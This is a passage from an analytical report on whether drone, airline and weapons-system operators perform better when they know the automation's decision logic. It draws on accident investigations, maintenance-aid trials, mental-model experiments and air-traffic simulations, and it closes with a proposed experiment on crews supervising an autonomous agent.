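An MQ-9A Reaper drone crashed on 13 June 2021 at a base in US Central Command's region, which includes the Middle East. According to Air Force Special Operations Command (AFSOC), the crew lost the downlink during take-off and the aircraft crashed before it left the ground.

The downlink carries the aircraft's video and instrument readings, so without it the crew has little idea what the aircraft is doing. Designers have to decide in advance whether an aircraft that loses the downlink during its take-off run should stop or continue taking off. Stopping is usually safer at low speed. Near take-off speed, there may not be enough runway left to stop, and an aircraft that gets into the air has time to recover the link.

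If the downlink fails during take-off, the crew has no reliable view of the aircraft and only seconds to use what it knows about the branch, whichever one the designers chose. That knowledge is more useful before take-off, when someone has to decide whether the branch suits the runway and what the crew should do if the link fails.

An MQ-1B Predator crashed on 8 March 2016 after it stopped sending data to the ground but continued to receive commands. The crew had no clear indication of this. The throttle at one of the ground station's two control positions was at idle, and the function that holds airspeed was on. At idle, the aircraft could maintain its speed only by descending, and it did so until it hit the ground. The U.S. Air Force found that the emergency checklists for a lost data link and a locked-up workstation were not clear or detailed enough.

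Memorising the lost-link profile would have done little to help the Predator's crew, because the aircraft was still following commands from the ground. They needed to know that the uplink was working and what commands their controls were sending. Cantwell's practice of turning off backup links near a border is meant to avoid similar uncertainty by leaving the crew fewer possible conditions to tell apart.

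### A written procedure that removed a backup

Following a procedure can also create a dangerous branch. In 2017, a Global Hawk flying from Edwards Air Force Base to Beale Air Force Base in California dived and broke apart after one of its navigation units supplied faulty data. The crew had turned off two of the aircraft's four units, as the standard procedures required. According to Air Force Times' *Faulty nav data caused drone to enter fatal dive, break apart* (2018), investigators concluded that turning them off substantially contributed to the crash. If all four had been left on, the aircraft would have kept using one of those two units, which would have supplied accurate data when the faulty unit failed.

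The investigators did not blame the crew or the maintainers. The crew carried out the written step, so knowing the procedures better would not have helped. Knowing how the aircraft chose among its navigation units might have led somebody to question the step. But the Air Force requires crews to follow the flight manual, and a pilot who doubted a step would normally have to report it and wait for a correction. This accident therefore supports teaching at least the people who write and review procedures how the system works, as well as which steps to take.

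### Fifty minutes of procedures on Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on an Airbus A380 burst about four minutes after the aircraft took off from Singapore with 469 people aboard. A turbine disc had broken into pieces, and the debris damaged about 650 wires, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013). The damage impaired the hydraulics, electrical power, flight controls, brakes, fuel system and the controls of the three remaining engines.

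The aircraft's monitoring system, ECAM, displays faults and the steps for dealing with them. It first showed that the engine was overheating, then filled with other messages. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* mentions reports of more than 50 warnings, but this is a press figure, not the investigators' count.

The crew told air traffic control that they needed about 30 minutes to work through the messages, but it took them about 50. The captain and first officer had unusual help from a second officer and two check captains in the cockpit. According to the ATSB, the five had more than 72,000 flying hours between them. Even so, when the cabin crew tried to reach them on an emergency line, the pilots mistook its horn for another ECAM warning and cancelled it.

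The ATSB thought that the normal crew would probably have responded similarly without the extra pilots. They might have stayed in the air longer or dropped less important tasks, but this probably would not have made the flight unsafe. The accident is therefore weaker evidence that two pilots could not have coped than that written procedures can take too long. A spreading fire or a faster fuel leak would have left the crew much less time.

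Airbus had documented procedures for the individual faults, but no page described this combination. The damage was worse than that modelled in the regulators' guidance on this kind of engine failure. Knowing every ECAM branch would have helped the crew with each message, but they still would not have known which wires the debris had cut. They also used judgement where following a procedure might have made things worse. When ECAM displayed several fuel messages, they decided not to transfer any more fuel because they could not be sure the tanks and pipes were intact.

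Before landing, the pilots checked how well they could still control the aircraft, and they checked again each time they changed its configuration. A pilot can find out whether an aircraft still responds to its controls without knowing the condition of 650 wires. This approach resembles the symptom-based procedures that nuclear plants adopted after Three Mile Island.

The crew also met an odd branch in the software that calculated their landing distance. The software multiplied the normal distance by a factor for each failed system. It also had a safety margin for variations in pilots' technique, which it applied differently depending on the aircraft's weight:

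- At or below the maximum landing weight, it applied the margin once for every failure.
- Above that weight, it applied the margin only once.

The crew entered nine failed systems and the maximum landing weight, and the software applied its margin once for each failure. With an illustrative margin of 5 per cent, this would have multiplied the landing distance by 1.05⁹, or about 1.55, on top of the factors for the failures themselves. The calculated distance was longer than the runway, and the software displayed "no result". When the crew entered the actual weight, which was 41 tonnes higher, the software applied the margin only once and calculated that they could land with 100 metres to spare.

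Few pilots would expect to need less runway in a heavier aircraft. The crew would have saved some time and worry by knowing about this branch, but they got a usable answer anyway by entering the true weight. They stopped about 150 metres from the end of the 4,000-metre runway. Airbus later calculated that they could have stopped in about 2,300 metres with maximum braking throughout.

### Patriot and misplaced trust

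During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot had wrongly classified both aircraft as missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, blames the crews' inadequate training and too much trust in the system's automation.

A crew could have known the classification rules in Patriot's software and still believed a wrong result. According to Hawley, crews needed training that prepared them to doubt the system. They would also have needed some idea of how often it misidentified aircraft, and a way to check before firing. Such knowledge is closer to the reliability figures Search calls for with uncrewed aircraft than to a fuller list of branches. It would have helped only if crews had time to act on it, and a crew that believes a missile is approaching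 has very little time.

### A wrong weight in the autopilot

The YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's two Collaborative Combat Aircraft designs, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), from the manufacturer General Atomics, traces the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and flights resumed on 21 May after a joint review with the Air Force.

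The YFQ-42's autopilot was new and designed for a fighter's sharp turns, with limits on its commands that change with speed. General Atomics' president, David Alexander, said it had flown about 43 times, according to Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The company's standard autopilot, for aircraft that do not manoeuvre hard, had flown close to 700,000 sorties.

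Alexander's company used an inversion autopilot, a type that starts with the motion required and works backwards to the control movements that should produce it. To do this, it needs an accurate model of the aircraft. As a simplified example, suppose the software overestimates the weight by 10 per cent. A command for three times the force of gravity would then produce

3 × (assumed weight / true weight) = 3 × 1.1 = 3.3 times.

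An error in the centre of gravity affects how strongly the nose responds to the controls and can make the aircraft unstable. In its statement, General Atomics did not give the size of either error or explain how they led to the crash.

A list of the autopilot's intended branches would probably not have revealed the fault, though this is an inference from the stated cause, not a finding of the review. The list might have included a correct entry stating that the autopilot keeps the aircraft within its limits. An operator could have learned every entry and still expected a safe take-off, because the autopilot followed the intended branch but used incorrect numbers. There was no sign that anybody knew about the miscalculation beforehand. If somebody had, the sensible response would have been to cancel the flight.

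A display of the weight and centre of gravity in use might have helped, if the error was present before take-off and somebody compared the figures with those for the loaded aircraft. More testing would also have improved the chances of finding the fault, but a fault that appears on one flight in 50 has a 42 per cent chance (0.98⁴³) of not appearing in 43 flights.

### The flights that nobody investigates

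These accidents can show that a particular piece of knowledge would probably have saved an aircraft, but not how much such knowledge reduces accidents overall, because investigators rarely study flights on which nothing went wrong. Other Global Hawk crews may have made a second approach without knowing that it was the last, and landed normally because the aircraft was at the right height. Others may have known and commanded a new route, which would not have led to an investigation.

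Suppose a branch starts on 10,000 flights, ten of which crash, and investigators find that in eight of the ten crashes the crew did not know the branch. Whether this suggests that ignorance is dangerous depends on how many of the crews on the 9,990 flights that did not crash were equally ignorant.

| Crews who did not know the branch | Crash rate without the knowledge | Crash rate with it |
|---|---|---|
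| 8,000 of 10,000 | 8 in 8,000, or 0.1% | 2 in 2,000, or 0.1% |
| 2,000 of 10,000 | 8 in 2,000, or 0.4% | 2 in 8,000, or 0.025% |

In the first case, knowing the branch makes no difference to the crash rate. In the second, crews who don't know it crash 16 times as often. The ten accident reports would be the same in both cases. Even the higher crash rate in the second case would not prove that knowing the branch prevents crashes, since crews who know more branches may also be more experienced.

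Successful recoveries are hard to count for the same reason. Investigators closely examined how one crew had coped with MCAS because the same 737 MAX crashed on its next flight. If mechanics had fixed the sensor overnight, far fewer people would have heard about that recovery.

Hindsight also makes it easy to overestimate what a crew should have known. After a crash, investigators know which branch mattered and can ask whether the crew had learned it, but before the flight it was one of many. A crew that knows 95 per cent of an aircraft's 300 branches still doesn't know 15 of them, and any accident caused by ignorance will involve one of those 15.

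The Air Force could collect some of the missing evidence from ordinary flights. Whenever an aircraft started an automatic branch, its crew could record what they had expected it to do, and analysts could compare these expectations with the flight log. Analysts could then count the wrong predictions that did no harm and the times a crew changed a plan because they knew what the aircraft was about to do.

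## Do operators who know the logic perform better?

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can choose who learns the logic. However, much of the best evidence comes from experiments with a toy control panel and with aircraft mechanics, so applying it to pilots requires extrapolation.

### A control panel for a starship

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to make a light flash on a small panel with a power switch, a three-position selector, two buttons and four lights. Everyone learned ten procedures, two for a working panel and eight for a panel with something broken inside.

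Half of them learned the procedures by rote. The others first read that the panel fired the phasers of the starship *Enterprise* and studied a diagram of how it did so. Power ran from the ship through an energy booster to two accumulators, and the selector determined which accumulator could feed the phasers. This second group had to pass a quiz on the material, and then both groups received the same training in the procedures.

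People who had studied the diagram took an average of 194 seconds to learn each procedure, compared with 270 for the rote group. Over three tests, the last a week later, they responded correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the rote group. They also worked about 20 per cent faster.

The diagram helped most when people could improve on what they had been taught. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made some procedures wasteful. For instance, if the booster's light stayed off when the power came on, nothing beyond the booster could work, but the taught procedure still had the user set the selector and press a firing button before reporting the fault. A week after training, the diagram group skipped such steps in 48 per cent of the cases where it was possible, and the rote group in 16 per cent.

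People spent an average of 1,141 seconds on the diagram and the quiz to gain this understanding, and then saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. At 76 seconds per procedure, they would have needed 15 procedures to recover the time. An automated aircraft has many more than 15 branches, but its diagram would also take much longer than 19 minutes to learn.

The diagram also caused mistakes. Based on Kieras and Bovair's error rates, the diagram group failed to press the first firing button about 49 times, compared with about 15 for the rote group. The diagram group had wrongly concluded that the panel couldn't work, so they didn't try. An operator who only partly understands an aircraft could likewise give up on an option that was still available.

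In one fault, the phasers had failed but the light for the main accumulator was on, which meant that the accumulator was working and there was no point in trying the other one. A week later, only 21 per cent of the rote group and 11 per cent of the diagram group handled this fault correctly. Most people tried the other accumulator anyway. They seem to have merged several procedures into a single rule, that if one accumulator doesn't fire the phasers, the other might. The extra step did no harm on this panel, but the diagram group had all the information they needed to see that it was useless.

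### Knowing what is connected to what

In another experiment, Kieras and Bovair asked ten people to work out how to use the panel without any written procedures, while thinking aloud. The five who had the diagram found their first procedure in an average of 7.4 actions, when the minimum was seven. Four of the five without it began with a procedure that needs only five actions, and took an average of 26 to find it. They tried the controls from left to right, or suspected the experimenters of changing the rules.

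When parts of the panel started to fail, people without the diagram took 23.1 actions per fault on their first run, while those who had it took 9.2. By the last run, trial and error had brought the group without the diagram down to 8.2, about the same as the diagram group's 8.4. Trial and error works well on a panel that resets after each attempt, but the Global Hawk crew at Grand Forks could not have used it to learn what happens after a second high approach.

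In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras (1984) then tried to find out which part of the explanation people had used. He gave 30 people different versions of the explanation and counted the actions they took to work out each procedure.

| Explanation | Without the *Star Trek* story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the controls | 24.3 actions | 17.7 actions |
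| What each control and light is connected to | 6.3 actions | 6.3 actions |

The people who got the story without the controls read several pages of invented physics about antimatter and collapsing rings of energy. The story may have helped a little, but with five people in each of the top two groups, the difference between 24.3 and 17.7 could easily be chance. Learning what the controls were connected to made a large difference, with or without the story, but general principles and explanations of how each component worked did not.

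The equivalent for an aircraft would be a diagram showing which measurements feed into which decisions. The diagram for Cantwell's three-hour hold would have an arrow from the clock to "return to base" and none from the fuel gauge. An operator could work out from the missing arrow that the aircraft might circle until it ran out of fuel, without memorising a branch or reading any code. This is an extrapolation from students at a panel whose parts either worked or didn't, but it suggests that the strict view and the case for short manuals are closer than they look, because a short description can support many correct predictions if it contains the right connections.

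Kieras and Bovair interpret their own results similarly. They think an explanation can be superficial and incomplete as long as the user can infer from it what to do. They expect an explanation to be useless when the procedure is simple or well practised, just as an account of the switching network would be useless to someone making a telephone call. They also point out that experts usually know both how a system works and what to do with it, so it is hard to tell from watching them which kind of knowledge they are using.

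### Aids that stand in for knowledge

For much of the 1960s and 1970s, the US Air Force pursued the opposite idea, that good enough written instructions could let a technician do the job without understanding the equipment. Foley's *Impact of Advanced Maintenance Data and Task Oriented Training Technologies* (1978) summarised the results for the Air Force Human Resources Laboratory.

The most expensive project, which cost $2.7 million and ended in 1969, produced step-by-step aids with pictures for the C-141 transport aircraft. In a controlled trial on routine jobs rather than fault-finding, experienced specialists took about as long with the aids as with ordinary technical orders, but made errors only with the technical orders. Apprentices with about five months on the aircraft, who had never done these jobs, also made no errors with the aids and were slightly quicker than the specialists.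 People from unrelated careers did about as well.

The same apprentices then repeated the jobs with ordinary technical orders. Although they had already done each job several times, they took about a third longer and began to make mistakes, though fewer than the specialists made with the same documents. Another group of apprentices, who had only the technical orders from the start, could not finish two of the three jobs. So the first group had learned something from practice with the aids, but still depended on them.

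An entry in *Training Research Abstracts* (1970) describes a test of high-school students who had 12 hours of training. Using the laboratory's aids, they could trace certain electronic faults and replace components as well as experienced technicians who used technical orders.

Finding a fault usually takes more judgement than replacing a part. *Evaluation of Three Types of Technical Data for Troubleshooting* (Potter, Hubbert and colleagues, 1976) compares three kinds of document on two moderately complex electronic systems, a Doppler radar and the computer that worked with it. The step-by-step aid gave the technician exact instructions at each point. The logic tree gave the questions and branches but left more of the detail to the technician. The third document was the conventional technical order.

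According to Foley, technicians with up to six months' experience found 89 per cent of the faults on the flight line with the step-by-step aid and 78 per cent with the logic tree. In the workshop, where the repairs are more detailed, the figures were 89 and 61 per cent. The workshop version of the tree had no pictures showing where the parts were, which may explain some of the gap there. The laboratory did not test these technicians with technical orders.

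It also counted the good parts that technicians replaced for each fault while they were looking for the bad one.

| Technicians | Step-by-step aid | Logic tree | Technical order |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, flight line | 0.77 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| New, workshop | 1.44 | 2.22 | Not tested |
| Experienced, flight line | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Experienced, workshop | 1.03 | 0.94 | 1.86 |

Experienced technicians in the workshop wasted about half as many parts with either the tree or the full instructions as with the technical order. They did about equally well with both aids, presumably because they could fill in what the tree left out. Newcomers couldn't, so they found almost a third fewer faults with the tree than with the full instructions.

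The Air Force chose the tree, which had cost $118,669 to write for the two systems, against $179,131 for the step-by-step version. Foley thought this was a false economy, because the people who paid for technical orders got no credit for the training and labour that better ones would save. New technicians in the workshop wasted 0.78 fewer parts per fault with the step-by-step aid. If each wasted part cost $100, the extra $53,604 spent on the aid's workshop version would be recovered after about 690 faults, before counting any saving in training.

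For an aircraft operator, the main weakness of these trials is that researchers chose the faults. A technician who succeeded on 89 per cent of those faults might do far worse on one that the aid's writers never considered. All the technicians in the fault-finding trial also had high aptitude for electronics. The aids had to be accurate too, and in a Navy trial on an auxiliary power unit, inexperienced technicians could not use the contractor's aids effectively until somebody had checked every step on the real equipment.

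Later Navy researchers tried a compromise, a decision tree with a diagram beside it showing how the circuit worked. Technicians who used it isolated faults more than twice as fast as those with conventional manuals, and gained almost twice as much understanding of the system. This suggests that operators can learn how a system works while following instructions, which could help them handle problems the tree doesn't cover.

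### Pilots who could not predict the autopilot

Airline pilots study their aircraft for weeks and fly it for years. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, studied how well these pilots understood the flight management system, which steers the aircraft along its programmed route. They surveyed Boeing 737 pilots and then tested others in a simulator. The pilots were good at the tasks they did on every flight but had much more trouble predicting what the system would do in unusual or urgent situations. Many did not know they had gaps in their knowledge.

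In one test, the pilots had to abandon a take-off at low speed. Most pulled back the throttles without disconnecting the automatic throttle, which at that speed could push the throttles forward again. Sarter and Woods also found inert knowledge, the psychologists' term for facts that a person can state when asked but does not recall when they matter. A pilot with inert knowledge of all the aircraft's branches would get full marks on a written exam about them.

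In a later study, Randall Mumaw, then at Boeing, worked with Sarter and the psychologist Christopher Wickens to track where Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during a realistic simulated flight. The pilots watched basic instruments such as airspeed and altitude far more than the display that shows which modes are active. They often didn't check a mode they had just selected, or notice that the aircraft had changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at a new mode but didn't work out what it meant for the flight.

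This last result counts against relying on either knowledge or displays alone. Pilots can't apply the right branch without checking the mode display, and checking it helps little if they don't know the branch. None of these studies compared two similar groups of pilots after teaching only one of them the missing logic. They are good evidence that experienced pilots have gaps in their knowledge and that the gaps lead to errors, but they don't show how many of those errors better teaching would have prevented.

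### How a condition drops out of a pilot's memory

Denis Javaux, a researcher at the University of Liège in Belgium, proposed that the gaps occur where they do because pilots forget the conditions in the manual that ordinary flying gives them no reason to remember.

The Boeing altitude-hold button, for example, works only when the aircraft is not following the glide slope. New pilots learn this condition in the classroom. On the line, it is met almost every time they press the button, so they have little reason to notice it, and after a while their working rule is just that the button makes the aircraft hold its altitude.

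Javaux calls this frequential simplification. It is hard to correct through experience. In a hypothetical case where a pilot presses the button 400 times a year and the aircraft is on the glide slope for one press in 500, the shortened rule is right 99.8 per cent of the time. The pilot would take 15 months, on average, to find out that it is wrong.

He also describes inferential simplification, in which people fill a gap in one rule by borrowing from a similar one. A pilot who can't remember what the button does on the glide slope may assume it does what it does during a climb or descent. The assumption is reasonable, and to the pilot it feels like knowledge. People using Kieras and Bovair's panel did something similar when they merged the accumulator procedures into one within a single session.

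If Javaux is right, flying more hours does not keep a pilot from forgetting the exception and might make it more likely, because each uneventful press confirms the shortened rule. A yearly simulator exercise on the exception would do more good, raising the pilot's average encounters with it from 0.8 to 1.8 a year. But an aircraft with hundreds of rare conditions would need hundreds of exercises, so instructors would have to limit them to the dangerous conditions.

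The Global Hawk's missed approach has the same structure. The rule "If the aircraft is too high, it goes around" is true of a first approach, and crews seldom fly a second. Even a crew that had once read about the extra condition for a second approach might well have forgotten it by the time they needed it. Supporters of the strict view usually focus on whether operators have been told every branch, but Javaux's account suggests that remembering the branches is harder than being told them.

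### Looking things up in an emergency

Barbara Burian, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, and her colleagues sorted crews' own reports of emergencies into "textbook" cases, which closely matched a checklist and the crew's training, and others that didn't. Crews handled most of the textbook emergencies well, but few of the others.

That contrast probably overstates what the checklists achieved. Emergencies that match no checklist tend to involve several failures at once, and would be harder for any crew, whatever document it had. The reports were also voluntary, so crews who handled an unusual problem well may not have filed one.

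The NASA researchers also considered how stress narrows a pilot's attention, so that he or she fixes on one alarm and misses others, and makes it harder to remember one fact while looking for another. A step such as "if the pressure is low and the valve was open before the fault, go to page 12" requires both attention and memory, though the person who wrote it at a desk would find it easy. The Qantas crew who worked through their messages for 50 minutes had five pilots to share this load and an aircraft that stayed in the air throughout.

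Burian's work therefore complicates the comparison between knowing a branch and having it written down, because a pilot under stress may fail to recall what was learned and may also fail to find the written version or read it properly. Both risks are reasons to keep the number of conditions in an emergency step small. They are also reasons for operators to make what decisions they can before the flight, such as changing a holding time, when there is no emergency to interfere.

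### Controllers and lost-link routes

Air traffic controllers also have to predict what an aircraft will do after it loses its link. They can see that it has begun to transmit 7400, the lost-link code, but not where it will go. In interviews for an earlier FAA project, controllers said they wanted to know the aircraft's intended route and how long they had before it turned.

*Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020) tested how soon controllers needed that information. In a simulation of high-altitude traffic, controllers received the aircraft's lost-link route one or four minutes after the code appeared. The aircraft then left its original route two or four minutes later. They received the route on paper, by voice from the drone's pilot, or automatically on their screens.

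Controllers said they could wait four minutes for the route, though they preferred to have it after one. They were less flexible about how soon the aircraft turned after that. When it turned two minutes after they received the route, many of them had not yet entered the change into their system. At 350 knots, an aircraft covers almost 12 nautical miles in that time. Controllers strongly preferred to receive the route automatically. Thompson and colleagues recommended providing it within two minutes and having the aircraft wait at least four more minutes before turning.

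The simulation can't show whether knowing the procedure helped controllers, because the researchers varied when and how the route arrived and whether communications were available, but not whether controllers had learned the route beforehand. It does show that correct information can arrive too late to use. A standard procedure that every controller already knew would probably help by removing the wait, but this would need to be tested.

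A student team working for the research organisation MITRE simulated 200,000 link failures, using reaction times measured in an earlier study with people (Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues, 2011, *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*). The simulated controllers took an average of 57 seconds to notice the failure, and in 2.5 per cent of cases they noticed only after the aircraft had made its first turn. The model assumes that controllers know the procedure, so it can estimate how often informed controllers would be late, but not how much worse uninformed ones would do.

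Dean and colleagues also assumed that controllers would keep other aircraft 15 nautical miles from a drone they couldn't predict and five from one they could, which makes the area to keep clear nine times as large around the unpredictable drone. The 15 miles was the team's own estimate. Controllers would plausibly leave more room around an unpredictable aircraft, and a simulation with real controllers could measure how much more.

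### An experiment on supervising an agent

The people in these studies lacked different things, which explains much of the apparent conflict between the results. The apprentices on the C-141 lacked instructions, and once they had good ones they hardly needed to understand the aircraft. People working out the starship panel for themselves had no instructions to follow, so an explanation of its connections helped them a great deal. The 747 pilots had both training and a display, but often lacked a reason to look at the display. None of these things would have helped the YFQ-42A's operators if nobody knew about the wrong weight in its autopilot.

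An operator supervising an agent may be in any of these positions during one flight. The Army's display experiments leave open whether a display beats a manual, or which kind of manual, when something happens that nobody planned for. A direct comparison would need at least four groups of crews, all supervising the same agent after the same basic training:

- One group would study a branch manual, with the agent's fixed rules and a decision tree of what it usually does.
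- Another would study a limits manual, with the boundaries the agent must respect, the fallback that enforces them, and how often its unexpected behaviour turns out to be faulty.
- A third would practise with a display of the agent's current task, its reason and its next action.
- The last would get nothing extra. Without this group, nobody could tell whether any of the aids was better than basic training.

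Each aid would have to take the same number of hours to learn. Otherwise the result might only show that more study helps. People spent 19 minutes on the starship diagram, and that advantage would be easy to overlook.

The hardest part would be finding events that none of the aids cover. The people who write the aids can't choose the events, since they will be tempted to cover any they think of. A separate team could devise the events after the manuals and the display were finished, and discard any they found mentioned in an aid. In one event, an agent might stay inside every limit but leave the fighter it is escorting exposed. In another, it might take a sensible detour that looks alarming. The agent's behaviour should be sound in about half of the events.

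Which crews score better also depends on how heavily a missed fault is weighted against an interrupted sound action. Suppose that in 20 faulty and 20 sound events, crews with aid A stop 18 of the faults but also 14 of the sound actions, while crews with aid B stop 15 faults and only three sound actions. If an interrupted sound action counts as 1 penalty point and a missed fault as 10, crews with aid A get 2 × 10 + 14 = 34 points and crews with aid B get 5 × 10 + 3 = 53, so aid A does better. If a missed fault counts as only 3, the totals are 20 and 18, and aid B does better. The experimenters should therefore publish both counts, so that each air force can apply its own weights.

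If each crew faced one event, the experimenters would need about 82 crews in each of the four groups, or 328 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 80 per cent correct decisions at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Giving every crew several events would reduce the number. But a crew that has just been surprised will be watching for the next surprise, while in real operations a critical event may come after months of quiet flights. Each crew's first event would be the most realistic, so the experimenters should report it separately.

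Some of the runs should include a lost link, so that crews have to rely on what they remember or have already changed in the plan. The experimenters should also test the crews again after six months of ordinary simulated missions. By then, according to Javaux's account, crews who had studied the branch manual would have begun to forget its rarest conditions, so the results could differ from those in the week they finished reading.
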